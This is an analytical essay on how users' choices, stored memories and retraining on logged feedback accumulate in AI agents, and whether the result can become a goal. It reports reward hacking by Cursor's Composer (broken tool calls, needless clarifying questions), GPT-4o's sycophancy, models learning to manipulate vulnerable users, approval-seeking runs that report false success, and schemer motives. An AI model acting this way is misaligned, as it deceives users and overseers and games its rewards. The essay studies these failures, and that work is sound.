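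The customer only wanted a refund, but one rating seems to have influenced how the agent treated other people. The record included the refund and the approval, but not whether the refund was justified. This was one simulated history with a small set of test requests, so in another run the agent's behavior might change at a different time or not at all. Whether seeking high ratings through refunds amounts to a new goal is a separate question.

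A more controlled version used 40 cases with handwritten memories of past actions and feedback. In one case, reassuring patients and suggesting deep breathing had earned good feedback, and the agent then gave the same advice to someone who had been shot. In more than 60 per cent of cases, leading models from 2025 took actions that had earned approval before but now harmed the user or the business. None of the models took those actions without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories to encourage harmful actions, so the test measures how strongly models can follow past approval, not how often real memories encourage such actions.

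*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of approval more directly by running the same three rounds of questions with and without feedback. The feedback came from a simulated user who praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious answers, and the software stored it with each response. In the first round, before there was feedback to retrieve, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers to 76.9 per cent of questions in both conditions. By the third round, the rate was 83.1 per cent with feedback and still 76.9 per cent without it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the third-round rates were 89 per cent with feedback and 81 per cent without it.

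Most of the unsafe answers therefore did not depend on the simulated user's approval. The researchers had put misleading entries in the memory from the start, which helps to explain the high rates in both conditions. Feedback added about 6 points for Qwen3-235B and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Comparing agents with and without memory would have combined the effects of the feedback and the misleading entries, so a study of users' choices also needs a control agent with the same starting memory but no feedback.

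Users and developers can reduce the influence of old approval without deleting the memory. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat their memories as references, not rules, and to decide each case independently. In the tests with handwritten memories, the average rate of harmful actions fell from 71.8 to 51.4 per cent. The programming agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still below the 99.4 per cent it had without the stored strategies.

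## Logged choices used to retrain the model

Instruction files, transcripts and memories change a run's starting text but not the model's weights. A company can also record what its users liked and train the model on those records. Any run of the retrained model can then show the behaviour those users liked, even for a person who has saved nothing and had no part in the original choice.

A logged preference is a record of a user's choice, such as a thumbs-up, a pick between two answers shown side by side, or an edit that a programmer kept instead of undoing.

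### From a click to new weights

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains a base model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In that stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

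Users can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers users would like based on past ratings.

With plain regeneration, the agent in the earlier example double-checked its figures in 10 per cent of runs, however often users picked those runs. If the company retrains the model on users' picks, that rate can rise, and the next round of picking starts from the higher rate. In Price's equation, the transmission term no longer has to cancel the gain from selection. Users then rate the new model's answers, so their new choices are recorded without any extra effort.

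Users can't measure this effect because they would need to compare two versions of the model, one trained with the logged choices and one without, and normally only the company has both.

### Whose choices count

The published rules of four companies differ mainly in their default settings. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* covers ChatGPT and Codex. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* covers consumer accounts, including their use of Claude Code. GitHub changed the rules for its programming assistant, Copilot, on 24 April 2026. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* says that training on data from its code editor depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. This setting is on by default for team members, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*.

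| Company | What it may train on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Individual users' chats and Codex tasks, unless they opt out | Temporary chats; business and programming-interface data, unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Consumer chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it | Incognito chats; raw content from connected services such as Google Drive |
| GitHub | Prompts, outputs that users accepted or modified, and ratings on the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans, unless they opt out | Copilot Business and Enterprise |
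| Cursor | Code, prompts and editor actions when Privacy Mode is off | Customer data when Privacy Mode is on |

If a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. OpenAI's opt-out also applies only to new conversations. When a user gives a rating, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, separates it from the user's identity, and may use it for training.

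These rules set out what a company may use, and a given choice may never reach a training set. None of the four lists regenerating an answer as a separate signal. GitHub comes closest to describing ordinary selection, since it lists outputs that users accept or modify. GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees had already raised acceptance rates in several languages, but it gives no figures.

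The people whose choices are used to retrain the model and the people who later use that model are therefore different groups. A firm on a business plan may get a model shaped by individual customers' choices, while its own choices are excluded from training by default.

### A more agreeable GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it pleased users at the expense of good answers. OpenAI found that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

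The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably contributed to the increase in sycophancy. OpenAI reported no comparison of the update with and without the ratings, so the size of their effect is unknown.

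Users' preferences also influenced the decision to release the model. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared ratings, preferences and usage, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. A preference for agreeable answers could therefore affect both the training and the check that was supposed to catch mistakes in it.

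Restoring the old weights stopped the new model from directly influencing later answers. Its conversations could still have passed the flattery on to later models if users rated the flattering answers highly and OpenAI trained on them. OpenAI did not report whether it excluded those conversations from its training data.

Meta isolated the effect of users' approval in a comparison reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The measure of approval was the heart that people could add to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received one. The researchers built a training set of a million examples, raised the share of hearts in it to 10 per cent, and trained a reward model to predict them. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, changing only the weight given to predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights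 for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

During this training, the model wrote four answers at a time and learned from the best one. A person who regenerates an answer three times and keeps the best is selecting in the same way, but in this training the selection changed the model's weights. Meta then randomly assigned real users to the three versions. The moderate version received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the strongest received 28 per cent more.

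Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions trained on hearts, and helpfulness fell further in the stronger one. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and companionship. The stronger version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave a heart when they ended a conversation warmly. The logs recorded the heart and the goodbye but not which caused the other, so training could raise the predicted score by adding goodbyes.

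The reward model had looked very reliable before this. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to score well on it. A measure can accurately predict users' reactions to ordinary outputs and still fail once a model is trained to score highly on it.

One person's choice usually has little effect on the new model. The training set contained about 100,000 hearts, so any single heart was a tiny part of the signal. The new model mostly learns what many users' choices have in common, and a preference that only one user holds will probably be lost.

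### Retraining Composer every few hours

Cursor trains its own programming model, Composer, on how users respond to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. Users' responses to that version are used in the next cycle, which makes the process cumulative selection in Dawkins's sense.

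Retraining Composer 1.5 produced modest gains in a comparison between versions, which was based on real users' work rather than a simulated user. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, while dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and delays by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues don't state whether these are relative changes or percentage points, or how many rounds of retraining produced them.

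The training also produced two forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. The first involved the tool calls Composer makes to read files and run commands. Cursor initially discarded examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

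The broken calls could plausibly have become more common without being rewarded. Each time a valid attempt failed, training made attempts like it less likely on similar tasks, so other outputs had to become more likely. Broken calls were the only kind of failure that training never penalized, because the logs left them out.

The second hack was harder to recognise because it involved asking clarifying questions, which good agents do when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. The reward never penalised asking too much, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened. The company noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. This doesn't settle whether shortcuts like these count as goals.

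Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training than in simulations, because people trying to get work done notice when the model fails. Each attempted hack then works like a bug report. This argument is convincing for failures users can see, but much less so for flaws they don't notice, such as the vulnerable code in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which agents rarely mentioned in their closing messages. Cursor's measure counts an insecure edit as a success if it stays in the project.

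The share of edits kept has a similar weakness. It will tend to rise if an agent avoids difficult edits, even if the agent gets no better at editing. This measure would be easier to interpret alongside the number of edits attempted and the share of requests that ended in working code.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. The users whose choices retrain such a model would largely be the same ones who use it afterwards.

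### How much a reaction reveals

Random errors in users' ratings tend to average out over millions of examples, but when many users err in the same direction, the model can learn that error as if it were a preference.

Politeness is one such error. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) covers 127 simulated deployments, some lasting a year, in which small Qwen3 models worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In an online shop, an agent that learned from the true outcomes raised its score from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed at that level.

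Kongsilp then replaced the true outcomes with a separate model's judgments of simulated users' reactions. One version of this model counted warm thanks for a failed attempt as approval. Of the five agents that relied on it, three had their scores collapse after the first night and end between 0 and 3, and they had largely stopped buying anything. A more careful version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five agents scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although failed work made up no more than a tenth of their training data. Kongsilp does not establish what caused the decline.

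Reading users' replies carefully can't help if users don't know whether the work succeeded. In a customer service test, customers often thanked the agent sincerely because they couldn't see that it had made the wrong change in a database. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, yet 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger agent's success rate fell from 23 to 4 per cent. The rate also fell for an agent that learned only from true successes, from 23 to 13 per cent, so bad examples don't explain the whole decline. With three deployments in each condition, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent could be chance.

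These agents were tiny by current standards, and one bad example could make up most of a night's training. A large company's model should be far less sensitive to a single bad example. But the customer service result doesn't depend on having few examples, because customers won't report mistakes they can't see, no matter how many customers there are.

Feedback in real conversations can also be biased towards unsafe answers. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large collections of chat logs for comments that praised or corrected an answer. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Han and colleagues saw the same tendency in Meta's data, where the reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Removing unsafe examples made little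 difference, so they relied on a separate safety reward.

Liu and colleagues also trained two older models to favour answers that had received praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints. The results were mixed. With one set of logs, the Mistral model's score rose from 3.09 to 3.88 out of 10 on a test of short questions. The Vicuna model's score stayed at 6.09 on that test and fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder one. Some of the noise came from the software that read the logs, which correctly classified only 55 per cent of messages in fully labelled conversations as praise, complaint or neither.

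The content of a written comment can be more informative than its tone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise answers that real users had criticised. A large model fixed the user's complaint in 89 per cent of cases when it received the comment and 70 per cent when it didn't. For a small model, the rates were 53 and 26 per cent. When only the revision made with the comment fixed the problem, an automatic judge preferred that revision 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. Earlier studies that relied on such judges may therefore have underestimated how useful users' feedback is.

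The experiment revised individual answers without retraining a model, so it leaves open how well models learn from feedback. Human checks also agreed only weakly with the automatic measure of whether a real complaint had been fixed. Agreement was good in tests with deliberately planted errors, and comments still helped in those tests.

More importantly for inheritance, Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that only 47.9 per cent of the comments contained a lesson that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the correction shouldn't become a general rule. It can be stored safely in that user's own memory, but training it into shared weights would change the answer for everyone.

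Training can also make a model behave differently with different users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others appropriately. Average ratings and spot checks could easily miss this.

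### Picking and retraining, round after round

The deployed cases show that logged choices can change a model, but they don't show what many rounds of retraining would do. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied that question mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They had in mind image services such as Midjourney, which makes four pictures from a request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures, so users' picks can reach later models even if Midjourney never trains on them.

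In the theory, a user sees K candidates, and each output x has a reward r(x) that reflects how much users like it. Here, an output's appeal means a(x) = e^(r(x)). The chance that the user picks a candidate is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all K candidates, so a candidate with twice the appeal of another is twice as likely to be picked. The next model trains only on the picked outputs and learns to produce them in exactly the proportions users picked them.

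With a very large number of candidates, one round gives

new share of x = old share of x × a(x)/ā

where ā is the average appeal of the current model's outputs. Repeating this t times makes each output's share proportional to its original share times e^(t·r(x)).

Standard preference training leads to the same kind of formula. It maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. In the best solution, each output's share is proportional to its original share times e^(r(x)/β). The two results match when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of picking and retraining therefore have the same effect as preference training with β = 0.1, although nobody estimates a reward or shows the model a rejected output in those rounds.

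For any number of candidates, Ferbach and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gain from each round:

new ā ≥ old ā + ((K − 1)/K) × Var(a)/a*

Here Var(a) is the variance of appeal among the current outputs, and a* is the highest appeal the first model can reach. The guaranteed gain is larger when the outputs differ more in appeal. As rounds continue, average appeal approaches a* and the variance falls to zero. Only the outputs users like best remain, in the same proportions to one another as in the first model's outputs.

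With many candidates, average appeal rises in one round by exactly Var(a)/ā. This is the selection term in Price's equation when appeal is both the trait and the measure of reproductive success. The transmission term is zero because the theory assumes perfect learning.

A trait that users prefer can spread quickly through retraining. Suppose 10 per cent of a model's outputs have a trait that makes an output twice as likely to be chosen as one without it. If users choose among many candidates, the odds of the trait double each round, rising from 1:9 to 16:9 after four rounds, when 64 per cent of outputs have it. If users choose between only two candidates, the trait spreads more slowly, and a share p becomes p(4 − p)/3 after each round.

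Companies can also mix in reference data, a fixed set of examples that stays the same from round to round. If half of each training set is reference data with the trait at 10 per cent, the new share with many candidates is

½ × 0.10 + ½ × 2p/(1 + p)

| Round | Picked outputs only, many candidates (%) | Picked outputs only, two candidates (%) | Half reference data, many candidates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
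| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 18.2 | 13.0 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 30.8 | 16.8 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 47.1 | 21.4 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 64.0 | 27.0 | 21.5 |
| Long run | 100 | 100 | 25.0 |

With reference data, the trait levels off at 25 per cent. At that point, users' choices raise its share to 40 per cent in one half of the training set, but the half made up of reference data still has 10 per cent, so the average stays at 25. The choices still have a lasting effect, but repeating them no longer adds to it.

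Ferbach and colleagues prove more general versions of both points. When every round includes reference data, average appeal always ends up above its starting level. If users see K candidates and the picked outputs also make up less than 1/K of the training set (a quarter for four candidates), the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data no matter how many rounds follow.

A penalty for moving away from an earlier model can have a similar effect, but only if that earlier model stays the same. If the penalty is based on the distance from the previous round's version, the shares after t rounds are proportional to the original shares times e^(t·r/β) under the formula, so the penalty slows the change but doesn't stop it. Cursor runs a set of tests on each new version of Composer, which can stop a decline that the tests measure but won't necessarily prevent other behaviour from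 changing.

Real rounds probably change a trait's odds by much less than a factor of two. But if each round raised the odds by only 1 per cent, they would still double after about 70 rounds, which would take around 15 days at one round every five hours.

Selection can also change things that users never meant to choose. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on ten kinds of picture, such as planes, cats and ships, and kept the pictures that a classifier could label most confidently. The rule favoured no kind, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, and the mix became increasingly uneven over ten rounds. When they mixed in real pictures, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

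"Reward" in these theorems means whatever makes users pick an output, including flattery and mistaken approval. The theorems also assume perfect learning, so an output the first model could never produce can't appear later, whereas real training can carry a behaviour into situations where nobody selected it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) reports that a few hundred ratings can lastingly change a model's behaviour for all its users, well beyond the contexts in which people gave those ratings.

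### When users' tastes change too

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users always want the same things. But people's preferences shift, and *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that models trained on people's choices made more errors for participants whose preferences were unstable. The model's own outputs may cause some of these shifts. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to cover this possibility, citing earlier research in which biased writing assistants changed their users' opinions.

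In this version, users' tastes move slightly towards the new model's average output after each round. A model trained only on picked outputs can end up producing almost any single kind of output, if that kind starts with a large enough lead in both the model and users' tastes. Users pick more of it, the model produces more of it, and users come to like it better. Two services with the same users and the same software could therefore end up producing different kinds of output because of where they started.

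Wei and colleagues tested this with the same ten kinds of picture. When simulated users started with a preference for planes, the share of planes rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When they started with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate. The new result is mainly mathematical, and these runs provide little evidence about changing tastes. Users moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's outputs in each round, and the fixed-taste theory predicts the same winners.

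Wei and colleagues prove that, with enough reference data, the model and its users settle into the same state wherever they begin. At the settings of the picture experiment, the proof applies only if fewer than one in ten billion training examples is a picked output. In the experiment, picked outputs made up a tenth of the training set, and the mix still stayed close to equal for 20 rounds with either starting preference. Reference data therefore seems to work far outside the range the proof covers, at least over that period.

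The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues tried to keep four kinds of picture at 8 per cent or more while users preferred planes. When an equal mix of all ten kinds made up half of the training set, the four were at 5.9 to 7.7 per cent after 20 rounds. A mix designed to protect the four kept them all above 8 per cent, though it made up only a third of the training set. A developer using this method has to decide in advance which behaviours to protect and be able to measure them. OpenAI had no such measure for sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update.

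## Whether what accumulates can be a goal

Retraining on users' picks can carry the gains of one round into the next, and durable files and memories can do the same on a smaller scale. How far a disposition can move over many rounds depends mostly on how much of the shift survives each one. Let x(t) be the total shift after t rounds, S the amount that selection adds in a round, and b the fraction of the total that survives into the next round. Then

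x(t+1) = b(x(t) + S)

The shift stops growing when each round loses as much as selection adds, which happens at bS/(1 − b).

| Rounds | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5S | 0.9S | S |
| 5 | 0 | 0.97S | 3.7S | 5S |
| 20 | 0 | 1.0S | 7.9S | 20S |
| Long run | 0 | S | 9S | No limit |

These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real agent. They assume that runs stay as varied as they were at the start, that users select equally strongly in the same direction every round, and that b never changes. These assumptions eventually fail. A user who always keeps the best of four runs has an S of about one standard deviation, so 9S would be about nine standard deviations above the starting average. Few habits can increase that much, and once a habit appears in nearly every run, users have little variation left to select from.

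The formula also treats old and new gains alike, although they can be kept at very different rates. If a fraction r of the old shift survives and a fraction h of the new selection gets into the record, the ceiling becomes hS/(1 − r). Suppose h is 0.36, as in the earlier example of a habit that the agent sometimes fails to record, load or follow. The ceiling is then 3.6S if r is 0.9 and 36S if r is 0.99. A user who rarely saves anything but never deletes could therefore end up with a larger shift than one who often saves and often deletes.

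The model that reads and rewrites the records can also push the shift in its own direction. Researchers who study cultural evolution distinguish selection that preserves a trait from transformation by the receiver, and *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) cites experiments on urban legends that found both. If rewriting adds a constant push m each round, the ceiling is (bS + m)/(1 − b). With b at 0.9, a push of 0.5S against the users' choices lowers the ceiling from 9S to 4S.

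*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) measured a plateau of this kind in the language of Llama 2 models over ten generations. From the seventh generation on, each generation changed less than the one before, and separate lines of models became more alike. A curve fitted to the changes gives a b of about 0.84. The lines drifted towards regular word forms and a narrower range of sentence constructions, which looks like a bias of the model itself. Filtering the text for quality slowed the process, raising b to about 0.91. A long line of models can therefore drift steadily and settle in a state that nobody chose.

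### What shrinks the shift or resets it

Deleting a record can erase the accumulated shift at once. Suppose inheritance is otherwise perfect, but each round has a 5 per cent chance that someone clears the record. Averaged over many users, this has the same effect as a b of 0.95, so the shift has a ceiling of 19S instead of growing without limit. The mass rewrites that Chakrabarti found in instruction files work roughly like this.

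Limited space causes more gradual losses, and software may fail to load a record that still exists. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) tested assistants on users whose tastes changed over time. For one user, the model kept editing a summary of her preferences. It crossed out spicy food and pork when she gave them up, added durian, and kept her rule about restaurant ratings. Searching memory for relevant records worked less well over her 20 tasks, mainly because the search missed stored preferences.

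Repeating a choice may also add nothing. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that agent memories store a repeatedly confirmed preference in the same form as an incidental remark. A note that the user prefers short answers reads the same after one choice as after fifty. Unless the wording gets stronger or more copies of the note accumulate, selection adds its S only once.

Users of a shared agent may push in opposite directions. If 60 per cent of rounds favour longer answers and 40 per cent favour shorter ones, the average push is only 0.2S, and with b at 0.9 the ceiling falls from 9S to 1.8S. If the direction is random from round to round, the average shift is zero, although any one line will typically still move by about 2S by chance.

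When a company replaces the model, the text survives, but the new model may follow it much more or much less closely, as the results from Tsuchida and colleagues suggest. A shift in the weights disappears if the company trains the next model from scratch, unless it reuses the old logs or the old model's outputs.

*TerraLingua* (2026) notes that if an agent's weights are frozen, any lasting change in its behaviour must come from artefacts such as files and notes. Clearing all of them would therefore return the agent to its original behaviour. But users seldom clear everything. A habit can survive in a code repository after the user has emptied the agent's memory, and the agent may then save it to memory again.

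### Telling a goal from a habit

A large shift can still be a habit. An agent that has come to write answers three times as long has changed a great deal without pursuing anything new. A goal-like change is a lasting shift in which the agent pursues an outcome across different tasks and by different means, and each part of that definition suggests a test:

- **New tasks.** The disposition appears in work unlike the work in which users selected it.
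- **New means.** When the usual method fails, the agent finds another way to the same outcome.
- **Removal.** The disposition persists after someone deletes the record that started it.

William James proposed in 1890 that we can recognise a mind by whether it pursues future ends and chooses ways to reach them, according to *Introduction to William James*. Experimental psychologists now use related tests to separate goal-directed actions from habits. In outcome devaluation, they make a reward less desirable and see whether the behaviour that used to earn it declines. In contingency degradation, they change the task so that responding prevents the reward (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*). A goal-directed action should change in both cases, while a habit should mostly continue.

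Both tests can be adapted to an agent that runs a program's test suite before reporting. Suppose the user tells it that the suite is broken and passes any code. An agent trying to deliver working code should check the program some other way, perhaps by running it on a few examples. An agent that only has a habit of running the suite will run it anyway and report that all tests passed.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that a goal-directed action can look like a habit if the experimenter doesn't devalue the outcome enough. Similarly, an agent's action could look like a habit if the agent overlooked a warning about the test suite, so the experimenter should first check that the agent can state what has changed. An agent may also fail to find new means because it isn't capable enough, whatever it is pursuing.

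The opposite mistake is to take a response to a cue for a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, steer through simple mazes to a goal square. In some mazes it needed a key to open a door, and it always collected the key. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs. In a maze with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key 67 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only these runs might conclude that collecting keys was one of the agent's goals.

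Arghal and colleagues state that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to agents, and they recommend examining a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural definitions are too permissive unless properly qualified. On a loose definition, an agent counts as pursuing any outcome it can't affect, because nothing it does could make that outcome less likely. A useful test therefore needs a situation in which pursuing an outcome and following a habit lead to different actions.

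The removal test can't identify a goal by itself, since an agent can re-record a habit too.

### What each channel has carried

The table shows whether the evidence for each channel meets the three tests. Finding new means is the hardest test, and researchers have studied it least.

| Channel | New tasks | New means | Removal of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking, with nothing stored | No effect expected | No effect expected | No record to remove |
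| Saved transcript | Mostly shown within one continued task | Not clearly tested | Copies and changed files may remain |
| Instruction file | Yes, wherever the rule applies | Not clearly tested | Little evidence |
| Agent-written memory | Yes, including unrelated work | Not clearly tested | Some of the shift can remain |
| Retrained weights | Yes | Suggestive evidence | Deleting the logs leaves the weights changed |

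There is strong evidence that an agent's memory of a user can affect its choices on new tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes about a user's private life and then an unrelated professional task. In one case, the notes said that the user liked to skim novels, and the agent had to choose between quick and comprehensive checks before merging a large product catalogue. When the notes showed a trait such as impatience or thrift, 38 to 83 per cent of the settings that mattered for safety, performance or regulation were worse than the agent's choices without memory, depending on the model. With neutral notes about the same kind of private matters, 5 to 12 per cent were worse.

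These are worst cases, because the researchers refined each of the 105 scenarios over several attempts to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as the word "quick" in both the note and the setting. When Dabas and colleagues swapped the notes between scenarios to remove such overlaps, 85 per cent of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41 per cent for GPT-5.4. Memory software worsened the drift by often dropping the personal context and storing the preference as a general directive.

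A preference for speed that appears in health care, finance and law has carried over to new tasks. But the agents only had to choose between settings, one of which always matched the trait. The experiment didn't remove the quick option to test whether the agent would look for another way to save time. A general leaning towards whatever sounds quick or cheap would explain the results as well as a goal of saving the user's time.

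Stored preferences can also widen without the user's help. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a liking for fast checkout that becomes, over many turns, permission to skip purchase confirmation. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for this in OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its instructions, memory and self-description in files. They simulated 24-turn conversations about everyday assistance and scored the changes to those files for weaker confirmation, wider tool use and more unchecked autonomy. They also ran versions of each conversation with one malicious instruction added. For all four models tested, the ordinary conversations scored within the range of the attacked versions.

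The attacked versions contained the same ordinary conversation, which may have produced most of their score, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds. The score also rates what the agent saved, which later runs might not have acted on. Still, Xu and colleagues show how a preference can grow between rounds. The user asked for something once, and the agent recorded it as a standing default. This growth corresponds to a positive m in the recursion.

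Transcripts have carried something closer to a goal, though usually a diluted one. Some models that inherited a trading session in which an agent had drifted from its goal kept buying stocks that served the wrong objective. *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier evaluation of goal drift, asked agents to state their goal at the end of a simulation. After the instructions had switched from one goal to another, stated goals that had drifted were almost always hybrids, such as a portfolio balanced between high profits and low emissions. Only GPT-4o mini ever stated the competing goal outright. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* reports preliminary evidence that frontier models sometimes continue misaligned actions already under way, and suggests they continue earlier behaviour most readily when they take the previous turns to be their own. In both cases the agent stayed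 in the situation where the behaviour began, so these results can't show whether it would pursue the same outcome elsewhere.

Part of Tallam's edited style remained after the original description was restored, which is the clearest result on whether ordinary preferences survive removal. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, found that goals the experimenters instilled could persist in memory through 100 unrelated sessions.

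The customer service agent that began granting refunds after a high rating is harder to classify. It may have learned a routine (refunds please customers), or it may have started to seek high ratings. An experimenter could stop the agent from granting refunds. If it then turned to discounts, flattery or requests for a good score, that would be evidence of a goal. The experimenter could also tell the agent that the company no longer counts ratings. If it was granting refunds to win ratings, it should then stop.

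Cursor's Composer avoided a bad reward in two ways, by making broken tool calls and by asking unnecessary questions. Training may have produced these as separate habits without the model pursuing the outcome they serve, even though they look like new means chosen to reach it. The deciding test would be to freeze the weights, block both shortcuts and see whether Composer tries a third. Similarly, the models that Williams and Carroll trained fitted their behaviour to the user, manipulating only vulnerable ones, but they could have learned a separate response to each type of user.

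### How selection could favour a new motive

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) give a general reason to expect more than habits to accumulate. They treat a model's decisions as produced jointly by many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that influence its actions. Training strengthens the patterns responsible for behaviour that scored well. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions predicted to lead to some result, so even a tendency to close every opening bracket in a program is a motivation. The term is used to predict behaviour and doesn't imply human-like desires.

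Selection acts on behaviour, so motivations that lead to the same favoured behaviour do equally well. An agent might test its code before reporting because it is pursuing working code, which is what the user wants. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three other kinds of motivation that could produce the same conduct, and that could score even better when the reward is flawed:

- A fitness-seeker pursues selection itself, or something close to it such as reward or approval.
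- A schemer pursues a later outcome of its own, and behaves well because being selected helps it get there.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower drives and routines that together fit the situations in which selection took place.

In terms of Price's equation, a motive becomes more common only where it changes something users can see, because users choose which runs to keep based on what they can see. In an invented example, half of an agent's runs aim at good work and half at approval. In nine tasks out of ten, the two kinds behave alike and users keep them equally often. In the tenth, the work has failed in a way the user can't see. The run that aims at approval reports success while the other reports the failure, and users keep the approval-seeking run twice as often. Overall, runs that aim at approval are 1.1 times as likely to survive each round. After ten rounds they make up 72 per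 cent of the total, provided that later runs inherit the motive in full.

Two other works make a similar point about developers' tests. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models beliefs that each have a test score and a separate true value, and shows that repeated testing can entrench harmful beliefs that score well. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* argues that developers correct only the drift they can detect, so undetected misalignment becomes more common over time. Both arguments apply to users, who usually check less than developers do.

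Several motives can produce the same behaviour, and Mallen and Shlegeris think that which one the model ends up with depends on other influences, including what it learned before reinforcement learning and how easily training finds each motive. General motives have an advantage in unfamiliar situations, where a collection of narrow habits may give no guidance. But if a company rewards only a few kinds of behaviour, narrow motives may be enough. Selection also reaches only the situations in which it takes place. A user who gives an agent much the same work every day covers very few situations, so that user's choices are most likely to produce a kludge of narrow habits.

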